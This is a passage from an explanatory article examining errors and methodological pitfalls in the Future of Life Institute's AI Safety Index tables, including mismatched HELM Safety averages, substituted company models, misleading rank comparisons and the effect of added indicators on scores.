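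Still, matching averages don't prove copying. Google and xAI also have the same average, 0.57, on a third suite, TrustLLM, and that average is consistent with both companies' component scores. A copying error in Google's column also wouldn't explain Mistral's mismatch. The AIR-Bench averages and component scores might come from different releases of HELM's results. FLI's November tables list the release, v1.16.0, but the Summer tables list only the retrieval date.

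The zero itself could also be the mistake. If 0.87 is the correct average of five tests, Gemini's BBQ score was about 0.86, and someone wrongly recorded it as zero.

The table therefore proves that Google's HELM Safety average isn't the mean of the five printed scores, and that its AIR-Bench average isn't any weighted mean of the four, but not who made the mistakes or which numbers are wrong. Comparing FLI's tables with the same release of HELM's leaderboard would show whether the error arose in copying. If the leaderboard also has the zero, Gemini's individual answers would show whether the run failed.

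A corrected score may never appear on the leaderboard. According to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers took over the project's upkeep on June 1, 2026, and no new evaluations will be added to its leaderboards. FLI had retrieved the results the day before the handover.

The error has almost no effect on FLI's ranking of companies. Like the CAIS results, HELM Safety makes up 1/54 of a company's overall score if the weights are equal. Even going from an F to an A+ on it would change the overall score by only 4.3 ÷ 54 = 0.08 points, while Google is 0.27 points behind OpenAI and 0.69 ahead of Meta. The error matters far more when HELM Safety is used to compare models, because how the zero is treated can move Gemini from joint fourth to seventh.

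FLI could fix this with a footnote and a dated correction that keeps the old numbers visible. It deserves credit for printing the component scores, because readers could not have found these errors from the averages alone.

### Comparing like with like

Substituting another model from the same company can hide a missing score. In November 2025, FLI's HELM Safety table listed Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as "not evaluated". Its AIR-Bench table gave both companies scores from other models, GLM-4.5-Air and Qwen3 235B.

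Using a related model's score is a form of hot-deck imputation, with a donor from the same company. That may be a better donor than a rival's model, but two models from one developer can differ in size, training and safeguards. FLI printed the name of each model, so a careful reader could spot the substitution. But it did not mark the AIR-Bench averages for Z.ai (0.55) and Alibaba (0.79) as coming from models other than those in the neighbouring table.

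Ranks need the same care as scores. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth when the Center for AI Safety launched its Risk Index in late 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the sixth-best average in FLI's table from six months later. The change from ninth to sixth isn't evidence of progress, because FLI's table has only eight tested models, one for each company, so ninth place wasn't possible.

### When the components change

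The last check is the easiest to forget, because a new edition usually looks like the old one. With n equally weighted components and an average of m, adding a component on which the system scores x changes the average by

(x − m) ÷ (n + 1)

If a model averages 70 on four tests and scores 40 on a new fifth one, its average falls to 64, although its behaviour hasn't changed. Removing the fifth test would raise the average back to 70, and a company could call that an improvement in a press release.

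Between its Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, the FLI index kept 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. Both are in Current Harms, which had seven indicators in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) and now has nine. If reviewers weight indicators equally, the four benchmark suites' share of that domain has fallen from 57% to 44%. The published grading scale, which used to run from 0 to 4.0 for an A, now goes up to 4.3 for an A+.

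FLI reports that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth between the two editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. These changes may well reflect what the companies did. Meta, for instance, published a more detailed safety framework. But better benchmark results can't explain Meta's rise, because Meta no longer has any benchmark results. In the winter edition, its Llama 4 Maverick scored 0.91 on HELM Safety and 0.71 on AIR-Bench.

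For xAI, readers can't separate the company's conduct from the effect of the two new indicators. FLI asks reviewers for one grade per domain, so nobody can recalculate Current Harms using only the seven old indicators. FLI could solve this by asking reviewers for two Current Harms grades whenever it changes the indicators, one with the new indicators and one without. If an index is made only of numbers, the publisher can calculate the same edition with both the old and new lists.

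More changes are likely because HELM, which supplies two of FLI's four benchmark suites, won't cover future models on its leaderboards. FLI will have to run those tests itself, find replacements or leave newer models' scores blank. If it chooses replacements, a company's next Current Harms grade could change for reasons unrelated to its models.

The CAIS Risk Index has been steadier, with the same six tests at launch and in FLI's table from May 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 33.6 at launch and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 34.8 in May, so the newer model is slightly less safe on this index. That comparison is fair only if CAIS kept the questions, grading and test settings the same. A version number beside each test would let readers check this, which they can't do from the test names alone.
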